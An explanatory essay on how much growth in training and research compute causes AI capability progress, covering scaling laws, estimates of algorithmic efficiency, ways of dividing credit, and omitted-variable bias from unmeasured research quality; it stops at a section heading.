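# Does More Computing Power Cause AI Progress? Reading the Correlation Between Compute and Capability

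## What would it mean for compute to cause AI progress?

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A computer tunes these numbers by working through data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. "Compute" is the capacity to do that arithmetic. Since about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train networks on graphics chips, the largest training runs have used more and more compute, and the resulting systems have become more capable. Neither trend is disputed, but it is harder to establish whether the growth in compute caused the growth in capability, and how much of it. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips are in effect assuming that compute does contribute to capability.

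The effect of compute on AI progress is hard to isolate because other inputs grew along with it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms (the code that fixes a model's architecture and training method) and compute. People produce and combine these inputs. All three have increased over the past decade, so capability was bound to correlate with each of them.

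### Three uses of compute

A claim about "compute" can be true of one use of it and false of another. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a given model. Research compute is used for experiments and trial runs, not for the final training of a model that the developer releases. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call it experimental compute. Inference, which means running a finished model, also takes computing power.

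*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, separates training from inference by cost. The developer pays for training once and can then copy the weights to any number of machines, but inference costs something on every use. Extra inference can partly substitute for training, because a model that runs longer on a problem, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can match a model with more training compute. In *GATE*, multiplying inference by ι is equivalent to multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), with m between about 1 and 2. At m = 2, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. This substitution works only over a few orders of magnitude, and a model that is too small for the task will fail however long it runs. Even so, comparing two models by their training compute requires knowing how much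 inference each used on the test.

### How researchers measure capability

The oldest measure of language models is loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as models improve, which makes it convenient for statistics, but few people care about it for its own sake. Benchmarks come closer to measuring what people care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, scored by the fraction solved. However, it can't distinguish between models that all score zero or all score close to full marks, and popular benchmarks can become saturated within months.

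One remedy is to join many benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model one capability number Y and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and then fit

score = σ( s × (Y − d) ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Because different models take overlapping sets of tests, the fit can rank two models that never sat the same one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a running measure of the most capable models, uses this method. It rests on the assumption that one number can stand for capability, which its inventors concede is false and adopt for simplicity; a model can be strong at code and weak at images.

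The scale has no natural zero or unit. Shifting or stretching all the numbers together leaves the fit equally good, so the scale is pinned to one benchmark by convention. "Twice as capable" therefore has no meaning on such an index, but differences between models are meaningful, so the return to compute is usually expressed in index points per doubling of compute.

### Scaling laws, algorithmic progress and effective compute

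A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a training run. The best-known version, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, take as their starting point, is

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens in the training data. L₀ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and by the finite amount of data. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, or about six operations per parameter per token. As an illustration, if both exponents are 0.3, making the model and the dataset each ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and halves the removable part of the loss. Halving it again requires another hundredfold increase in compute.

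The constants depend on the training recipe, so changing the architecture or cleaning the data changes the loss reached with the same compute. Researchers therefore measure better methods by the compute they save. They define algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. A new method that reaches the old result with half the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. In an essay for its newsletter, Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because the usual measurements cannot separate better algorithms from better data, and a good part of the saving may come from the data. "Algorithmic progress" is still the common term, and it includes gains from better data.

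Effective compute is A × C, where C is the compute used in training and A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in some base year. If a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and methods four times as efficient as the base year's, it has the same effective compute as a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. On a graph of capability against compute, the new methods shift the whole curve to the left.

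That picture holds only if the old and new curves are parallel. Some innovations instead make the curve steeper, so their compute-equivalent gain is small in a small run and large in a large one. No single number A can describe such a scale-dependent innovation. Growth in training compute will then show up in the statistics as algorithmic progress, even if nobody has invented anything new.

### Four quantities under one name

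People who claim that compute drives AI progress may have any of four things in mind.

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Slope of a trend | How much more capable have models with more compute been? |
| Share of past progress | How should one divide the gains already made among their sources? |
| Direct effect | What would a larger training run achieve with algorithms and data methods as they are? |
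| Total effect | What would more hardware achieve through every route, better algorithms included? |

The slope comes from plotting capability against the logarithm of training compute and fitting a line. It works well for forecasting as long as everything that rose together in the past keeps rising together. But we cannot use it to predict what would happen if someone changed compute and held everything else fixed.

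Compute and algorithms work in combination, so dividing the credit for progress between them requires a rule. Suppose that a model scored 10 on some test at the start of a period. More compute alone would have raised the score to 30 and better algorithms alone to 20, while both together raised it to 60. Counting compute first credits it with 20 of the 50 points gained, and counting it second credits it with 40. The Shapley decomposition, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders, which gives compute 30 points, or 60 per cent. But without the extra compute, progress would have been 80 per cent smaller, because better algorithms alone would have added only 10 points. Even that figure assumes that the better algorithms would have existed without the extra compute, which may not be true.

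Shares also depend on how fast each input grew, so they differ from the marginal effect, which is the change in capability that a small change in compute would cause from its present level. If capability depends only on effective compute, A × C, then doubling C always has the same effect as doubling A. If compute doubled ten times over some period while algorithmic efficiency doubled five times, compute's share, counted in doublings, is two-thirds. If compute had not grown, its share would be zero, but the next doubling of compute would still double effective compute. The size of compute's historical share therefore does not prove whether more chips would help much now. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes similar questions about what past progress depended on, what it would have looked like under different conditions, and what future progress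 will depend on.

The direct effect is what causal inference calls a controlled direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines this as the change in the outcome when one changes the cause while holding the other variables at chosen values. The size of the effect can depend on those values. Because some innovations are scale-dependent, ten times more training compute may improve a recent architecture far more than an old one, so compute has a separate direct effect for each state of the art.

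For the total effect one also needs an account of where algorithms come from. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supplies a compact one. Capability is some function of A × C, and algorithmic efficiency grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) × R^λ,

where R is research compute and φ and λ are positive constants. The exponent λ governs how much faster research goes with more experiments. The exponent φ makes further gains harder as A rises, on the theory that researchers find the easy ideas first. If research compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth at λ/φ times that rate.

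Suppose training compute and research compute grow equally fast, and λ equals φ. Algorithmic efficiency then grows exactly as fast as training compute, so each accounts for half of the progress. But in this model hardware drives both. If all hardware were frozen, training compute would stop growing at once and algorithms would improve ever more slowly. Training compute's half share, though correct, would therefore badly underestimate how much progress would be lost in a freeze.

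The example makes the strong assumption that research effort consists only of compute. The paper adopts it because it is plausible and keeps the equations simple. If ideas come mostly from people, hardware contributes much less to A. Either way, the equation implies that research compute affects how fast algorithms improve, so a laboratory that loses half its chips keeps the algorithms it has already found. The total effect of hardware therefore depends on the period over which it is measured, and over a few months it may hardly differ from the direct effect.

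### A causal diagram

One can draw these relations as a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Written out, the arrows are:

- Chip supply and price affect training compute and research compute.
- Funding affects training compute, research compute and the hiring of researchers.
- Researchers and research compute produce algorithms.
- Algorithms, data and training compute produce capability.

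Cunningham and colleagues have published a similar model with two kinds of feedback added. Capable AI systems help write better algorithms, and they earn revenue that pays for more compute. The diagram can include these loops if we date each variable, because the capability of this year's models can affect next year's funding but not earlier capability.

In their model each arrow has a strength, which they express as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total effect is the sum of the strengths of all the routes. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for researchers in physics education, uses the same arithmetic in a small example with linear units. A cause has a direct effect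 of 0.35 on an outcome. It also affects an intermediate variable with strength 0.2, which affects the outcome with strength 0.65, so this second route adds 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The total effect is 0.48.

Research effort, meaning the people and experiments that go into new methods, has an awkward place in the diagram. Consider two laboratories that pay the same price for chips. An investor doubles the budget of one of them, which spends the money partly on a larger training run and partly on better researchers. A year later its model is well ahead. Anyone who compares the two laboratories by training compute alone will credit the chips with whatever the new researchers achieved. The misleading route runs backwards from training compute to funding, and then forwards through researchers and algorithms to capability. Such a route is a "back-door path", and Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A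 Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, show that a variable which blocks it is a good control even when it is not itself the common cause. Here research effort is a confounder, and the right course is to compare laboratories with equal research effort. (If the money also bought better data, that route needs blocking as well.)

Talent, like money, can affect both algorithms and compute, because gifted researchers design better algorithms and attract the investors who pay for chips. Algorithms may also directly affect training compute. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose the size of a run after seeing how well their methods do in smaller tests. Good results might encourage a larger run or make one unnecessary.

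If instead the price of chips halves and both budgets stay the same, both laboratories train larger models and run more experiments, some of which turn up better methods. Research effort rises, as before, but this time because chips are cheaper. It is now a mediator, meaning that chips affect capability partly through it, so an analyst who holds it fixed leaves out that part of the effect. In the primer's example, the estimate would drop from 0.48 to 0.35, which is correct for the direct effect but too low for the total effect.

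So whether to control for research effort depends on which effect we want to estimate. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) makes this point about controls in general, and also warns that holding a mediator fixed may not isolate even the direct effect. Suppose that skilled engineers both invent better algorithms and prepare better data, and that nobody has measured their skill. If we compare laboratories with equally good algorithms, those with fewer chips probably had better engineers, who will also have prepared better data. The comparison then makes chips look less useful than they are, because better engineering partly makes up for having fewer of them.

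In practice, investors' money pays for some research effort and cheap hardware makes some of it possible, but a table of models with their compute and release dates does not show how much comes from each. The diagram suggests that, to estimate the total effect of hardware, one should hold fixed the funding and talent that laboratories had before the hardware changed, and let research compute and algorithms change in response. Later funding should not be held fixed, because cheaper chips may have raised it by making better products possible. The cleanest case would be a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes how many chips a laboratory can get for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research.

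The effect of an intervention also depends on where in the diagram it acts. In *revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that halting very large training runs would do little to slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find new methods in many small runs. Another objected that compute causes algorithmic progress, so algorithms will stagnate when compute does. The reply was that chips would keep getting cheaper under such a halt. Both positions are consistent with the diagram. A cap on the size of training runs limits training compute but leaves laboratories free to use their chips for experiments, whereas a chip shortage acts earlier in the diagram and reduces both training compute and research compute.

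## How do studies divide AI progress between compute and algorithms?

The simplest way to divide the credit uses only two growth rates. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it grows twelvefold. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and compute's share of the growth is ln 4 / ln 12, or about 56 per cent. Effective compute therefore doubles about 3.6 times a year, with 2 of those doublings coming from compute and 1.6 from algorithms.

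Compute's estimated share of AI progress depends on the growth rates used for compute and algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates about fivefold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, using the fivefold estimate instead of the fourfold one raises compute's share only from 56 to 59 per cent. The algorithmic rate matters more because estimates of it differ more. Researchers have published rates of both sixfold and twentyfold a year, which would make compute's share 44 and 32 per cent respectively if compute grows fourfold.

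This accounting treats compute and algorithms as independent, as if each would have advanced just as fast without gains in the other. It also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. The calculation cannot test either assumption. Engineers can count operations, at least roughly, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency, and the studies disagree mostly because they infer it in different ways.

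### The compute needed for a fixed result

One approach is to measure how little compute a newer method needs to match an older system's result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained open-source versions of later networks until each reached that accuracy, and calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

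By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew roughly 1.7-fold a year. Over the same period, hardware would have become 11 times more efficient under Moore's law, the rule that chips double in capacity every two years.

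This method needs hardly any statistics, but its result depends on small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The result also depends on the task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, so the compute required halved every six months.

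The method also measures progress only towards results that somebody has already achieved, so it doesn't count the advance that first achieved them. AlexNet's own contribution counts as zero, for example, even though earlier techniques might have needed an absurd amount of compute to match its accuracy. The two researchers therefore think their figure probably understates algorithmic progress. They also multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Under the logarithmic rule, compute accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, but they said they were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

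### Efficiency as what compute leaves unexplained

Few language models reach exactly the same loss, so it is hard to hold the result fixed. In their 2024 paper Ho and colleagues instead gathered results for 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law to all of them at once. They added one assumption, which is that better methods make every parameter and every training token count for more as time passes:

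L = L₀ + a / (N·e^(gt))^α + b / (D·e^(ht))^β.

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The model's release date is t, in years after a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more effective. Since training compute is about 6ND, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

Their preferred version omits L₀, which the data are too noisy to estimate, and puts g + h at about 0.99. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year that later writers usually round to 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

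If two models have the same number of parameters and training tokens, but the one released four years later has a lower loss, the equation can only attribute the difference to the release date. Economists measure technical progress similarly, as the growth in output that measured inputs do not explain, called the Solow residual. Cunningham and colleagues draw this comparison and add that the standard model is wrong if the gains from new methods depend on scale.

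The residual includes everything the measured inputs miss, such as cleaner training data and perhaps a gradual drift towards more favourable ways of running the tests. The paper also splits the efficiency gains into better use of parameters and better use of data, with most of the gain coming from data. But Epoch AI's essay on software progress reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that split, while the overall rate stayed fairly stable.

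The data also do not settle the form of the equation. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the rest. Their preferred version accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the left-out results. Versions in which the exponents α and β change over time did almost as well, at 88 to 91 per cent. The difference matters because, if the exponents change, the benefit of new methods depends on scale. When the researchers dropped all models built on the transformer, the architecture that has dominated language modelling since its invention in 2017, the central estimate barely moved, but the confidence interval widened enough to include no progress at all. Part of the problem, they write, is that scale and better algorithms arrived together, so the data contain few cases of one without the other. Using updated data, Epoch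 AI now gives the same central estimate, 3-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

The 2024 paper divides the credit in two ways. The first extends the trends from 2014 to 2023. By this estimate, algorithms contributed a factor of about 22,000 and physical compute a factor of about a million, so compute accounts for 58 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. This is an extrapolation, and the researchers did not observe an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the dataset.

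The second is a Shapley decomposition of the improvement between pairs of well-known models. It attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scaling (more parameters and training tokens) and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms, depending on the pair. Scaling accounts for 59 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a better one from 2016, and 93 per cent from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, which the paper dates to 2021.

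The paper finds no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018. If anything, efficiency improved slightly faster. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that compute grew even faster.

They also estimate that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain was about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46, which would make it about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years. They concede that this may be too low if the transformer also made very large training runs worthwhile. In that case, some of the progress credited to compute depended on an algorithm, and the assumption that compute and algorithms contribute independently fails for the most important innovation of the period.

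### Why the published rates differ so widely

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with their combined capability scale in place of loss. They assumed that a model's capability Y depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its algorithms, b:

Y = k ln F + b.

The slope, k, is hard to estimate because models with more compute usually have better algorithms too. The researchers looked for families of models that share the same algorithms and training data and differ only in the size of the training run. They found enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the average slope within these families was 0.168. They used this slope to calculate b for other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),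 or about 6, each year.

Comparing models within a family comes closer to measuring the direct effect of compute than anything else in these studies, because it holds the recipe fixed. But each family has only four models, and the results vary widely. Llama 2 gives a slope of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a slope of 0.12 and a rate of 20-fold a year. The researchers cannot explain why Llama 3.1's slope is different. The slope is in the denominator of the exponent used to calculate the rate, so a modest difference in slope produces a large difference in the rate.

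The same paper also estimates the slope in other ways. Fitting a single line through all models, regardless of recipe, raises the slope to 0.22, because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute, and the slope includes the effects of both. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress then falls to 2.7-fold a year. Adding the release date to the regression shifts some of the effect attributed to compute onto the date, and the rate rises to 20-fold a year. Ho and colleagues trust both estimates less than the family-based figure, because compute grew as algorithms improved.

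Another way is to skip the equation and look for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this to models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median slope implies a 16-fold efficiency gain each year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold. Such lines often rest on a few models, and a single pair can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about five times less compute, which implies a 244 million-fold (5¹²) improvement per year.

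The last column of this table applies the arithmetic from the start of the section to the main estimates, with compute growing fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Compute's implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7× | none | 73% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), language-model loss | 3× | 1.5–64× | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), slope from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× | 58% |
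| Ho and colleagues (2025), slope from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression with release date | 20× | 7–40× | 32% |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20× | 2–200× | 32% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 38% |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, summarises the literature's central estimates as ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. With error bars included, the pre-training estimates in a 2026 Epoch AI essay run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The essay attributes this wide range mainly to poor data, because developers often do not disclose training compute and benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend. Its own best guess of 10-fold is meant to include post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length, but there are hardly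 any public figures on post-training compute.

Some writers find more agreement among the estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines a halving time of 8.4 months for language models, one of 9 months for image classifiers and a 3-fold yearly gain inferred from the falling price of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from three sources. These three figures only weakly confirm one another, because one describes the compute needed to train a model, another describes the price of using one, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

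Part of the spread in estimates is real, because the studies measure different kinds of progress. MIRI uses "catch-up" to mean matching a capability that some model already has. One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. Studies usually count only the small model's compute, so they record a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But the small model could not have existed without the large training run, so the gain does not show that anyone could reach a new level of capability with thirty times less compute.

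### A third of the variation, most of the frontier

In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024, algorithmic efficiency depends only on the release date. A model released in March by a leading laboratory therefore counts as having the same algorithms as one released in March by a hobbyist. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop that assumption. They assembled 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

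ln( y / (1 − y) ) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual.

y is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of y, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores are hard to move. C is training compute. The period term is a constant for each of three time periods and represents progress that all developers share. The developer term is a constant for each of ten major companies, with the remaining developers grouped by size. The residual is whatever is specific to one model.

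A tenfold increase in compute goes with a rise of 0.79 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. Any other term that adds δ to the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/0.79). By this conversion, shared progress between the first period and the last was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.4-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

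That agreement is less solid than it looks. In the regression, all of the shared gain appears between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. When the researchers include only the 122 models from the major developers, the coefficients imply a shared gain of about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

Differences between companies are larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. The largest advantages tend to belong to companies that specialise in small models, although that pattern is not statistically significant. Microsoft's figure therefore does not show that it leads at the frontier. A company's advantage may also come from better data or the use of larger models as teachers, since the regression's developer term covers these as well as algorithms. Epoch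 AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic training data can do. Models from the same company also differ a great deal. After the regression accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency still gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues give two estimates of how much compute explains, and they seem to conflict. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in performance. Among the best-scoring models of each period, it accounts for 77 per cent of the score for the first such model (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and 88 per cent for the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). They summarise this second result as 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance.

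The first figure describes differences among models, many of which hardly differ in compute. Most of the sample comes from a public leaderboard full of modified versions of other people's models. The researchers found dataset sizes for 211 base models, which underlie 770 leaderboard entries, and gave each modified version its base model's token count. Two versions of one base model can score quite differently, but their recorded compute is practically the same, so compute cannot explain the difference. In a sample limited to major developers' models, which leaves out most of these variants, compute's share rises from 32 to 45 per cent.

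The second figure breaks down a single model's score, starting from some floor. The published coefficients reproduce both 77 and 88 per cent if the starting point is a training run of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, for which the regression predicts a score of about 0.1 per cent. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, nearly ten orders of magnitude more, so the compute term is bound to be much larger than everything else. Even the 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models is only 1.6 orders of magnitude.

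Comparing the two top models avoids the need to choose a floor. The score rose from 30.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression divides this increase as follows.

| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |

The parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding. Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement because it grew about 5,000-fold, far more than the other factors, and because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model of its date.

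This result is sensitive to the slope. The value of 0.79 comes from models of every size, but the slope is only 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models. With that lower slope, the same 5,000-fold increase in compute would contribute 1.7, or about 70 per cent of the improvement rather than all of it.

The 5,000-fold increase depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, because OpenAI has not published the model's size. When models with such estimates are excluded, the top model at the end of the sample is DeepSeek V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues report that compute is still the largest source of frontier progress in that case, and also on a separate mathematics test.

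The sample leaves out reasoning models, which spend a lot of compute on each answer, because the researchers had no data on that compute. Its frontier therefore falls somewhat short of the real one. On Ho and colleagues' combined scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below the 2.28 of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When Mertens's team added the ten reasoning models for which they had scores, scale explained less of the frontier progress but remained the largest factor.

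The same regression gives very different results away from the frontier. The smallest major-developer model able to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro used 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the beginning, and including small developers raises the factor to about 8,000. Compute's contribution here is negative because the later models used less of it, while shared progress and company-specific methods each account for about half of the gain. Whether compute or algorithms drive progress therefore depends on whether progress means reaching a new capability or reaching an existing one with less compute.

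Mertens and colleagues conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly. This is a causal claim, and neither of their percentages can support it. The 32 per cent depends on how widely compute varies in the sample. If every developer had used the same amount, compute would explain none of the variation between models, even though more of it might have improved every model. The 88 per cent depends on the floor. Both calculations also take the methods of each period as given, so they cannot establish whether the methods of 2022 would have made good use of 5,000 times more compute, or whether anyone would have found the methods of 2025 without that extra compute.

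For a laboratory about to lose some of its chips, the slope matters more than either percentage. If 0.79 were the true direct effect of a tenfold increase in compute, halving the compute behind GPT-4.5 would have lowered its log-odds by 0.24 and its score from 84.6 to about 81 per cent. With the slope for larger models, the score would have fallen to about 83. Halving a factor that "explains" 88 per cent of the score could therefore lower the score by only two to four points. These estimates assume that the slope is causal, but it isn't if the developers with the most compute also did better research in ways that the developer term doesn't capture.

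## How does unmeasured research quality distort the estimates?

A regression can show the effect of more compute only if the developers who used more of it did not also have better or worse methods than their rivals. Whitfill points out that Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation relies on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Anson Ho himself, writing for Epoch AI, has since called this assumption "clearly false".

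Laboratories choose the size of a run partly based on how good their algorithms are. If a regression leaves out algorithm quality, its estimate of the effect of scale will therefore include some of the effect of good or bad methods, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. If differences in quality between laboratories were unrelated to scale, they would make the fit noisier but do little harm, because the errors would tend to cancel. Whitfill's note works out the direction and size of the bias.

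### Deriving the bias

To keep the algebra short, Whitfill considers only the data. He supposes that the model is so large that its size adds nothing to the loss, and that no part of the loss is irreducible. In the notation of the previous section, this leaves

ln L = ln b − β(ln D + h·t + ε).

The slope β sets how fast loss falls as the dataset D grows, t is the release date in years, and h is the true yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The new term, ε, is hidden quality, or how much better a model's methods are than the average for its date. The logarithms are natural, so with ε = 1 each token reduces loss as much as about 2.7 tokens would under average methods. Hidden quality has no trend over time, because any trend would be part of h.

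An analyst who cannot observe ε fits the same equation without it and gets estimates β̂ and ĥ. We can see how these differ from the true values by separating scale from date. Suppose datasets grow by m log units a year on average. Let u be the deviation of a model's log dataset size from that trend, and let v be the variance of u. Since the regression includes the release date, it can estimate β only from u, by comparing models whose datasets are larger or smaller than usual for their date. The estimated slope β̂ is the covariance of u with −ln L, divided by v.

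By the equation above, −ln L contains β·ln D, β·h·t and β·ε. The covariance of u with ln D is v. Its covariance with t is zero, because u is what remains after the trend is gone. Its covariance with ε is s, the covariance of log scale with hidden quality. Adding these up gives β(v + s), and dividing by v gives

β̂ = β(1 + s/v).

If laboratories with good methods also use more data, s is positive and the estimated slope is too steep.

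The rate of algorithmic progress follows from the average trend. Log loss really falls by β(m + h) a year, where m comes from larger datasets and h from better methods. The fitted equation has to reproduce that trend, so β̂(m + ĥ) = β(m + h), and therefore

ĥ = (m + h)/(1 + s/v) − m.

When the estimated slope is too steep, growth in scale seems to explain more of the yearly improvement, and less is attributed to algorithms. The bias in measured algorithmic progress therefore has the opposite sign to s. Whitfill proves this assuming that datasets have been growing, that more data and better algorithms both help, and that s is greater than −v. At s = −v the estimated slope would be zero, and below that more data would appear to raise the loss. The same derivation works with parameters or compute in place of data.

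### How large the bias could be

Suppose that efficiency truly improves by 1.0 log unit (2.7-fold) a year and compute grows by 1.4 log units (fourfold). Let v be 1, so that models typically lie within a factor of 2.7 of the trend in compute. If s is +0.25, measured efficiency growth is 2.4/1.25 − 1.4 = 0.52 log units (1.7-fold) a year. If s is −0.25, it is 2.4/0.75 − 1.4 = 1.8 log units (6-fold). Under the logarithmic rule, compute's true share of progress is 58 per cent, but the estimate would be 73 per cent in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

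The bias is larger when compute closely tracks release date, because v is then small and few models are unusually large or small for their date. In the next table, hidden quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 log units and a correlation with scale of 0.5 or −0.5. Only the spread of compute around its trend changes from row to row.

| Typical distance from the compute trend | s/v | Measured progress, positive correlation | Measured progress, negative correlation |
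|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 7.4 | ±0.125 | 2.1× a year | 3.8× a year |
| Factor of 2.7 | ±0.25 | 1.7× a year | 6× a year |
| Factor of 1.6 | ±0.5 | 1.2× a year | 30× a year |

The true rate is 2.7-fold in every row. In the bottom row, the estimated rate could still match almost any in the published literature, depending on whether the better laboratories used somewhat more or less compute than usual. A larger sample would not help, because the formulas describe what the regression converges to with unlimited data.

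A correlation of roughly 0.4 between compute and efficiency would be enough to produce a ratio of 0.25. In the sample that Mertens and colleagues assembled, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, and they found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The estimate of 0.4 assumes that both quantities are bell-shaped on a log scale, which gives standard deviations of about 2.2 and 1.4 log units. It is rough, because the 41-fold gap includes noise in the benchmark as well as real differences in method.

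Whitfill also ran a simulation using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set β to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45 per cent a year, about half of what they had found. He then gave each model a random hidden quality, varied the correlation between quality and dataset size, and ran the regression 1,000 times for each correlation. The estimated rate of progress was 16.5 per cent a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Both results agree with the formula if s/v is about ±0.25 and datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on how much hidden quality he assumed.

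### The gap between 0.37 and 0.04

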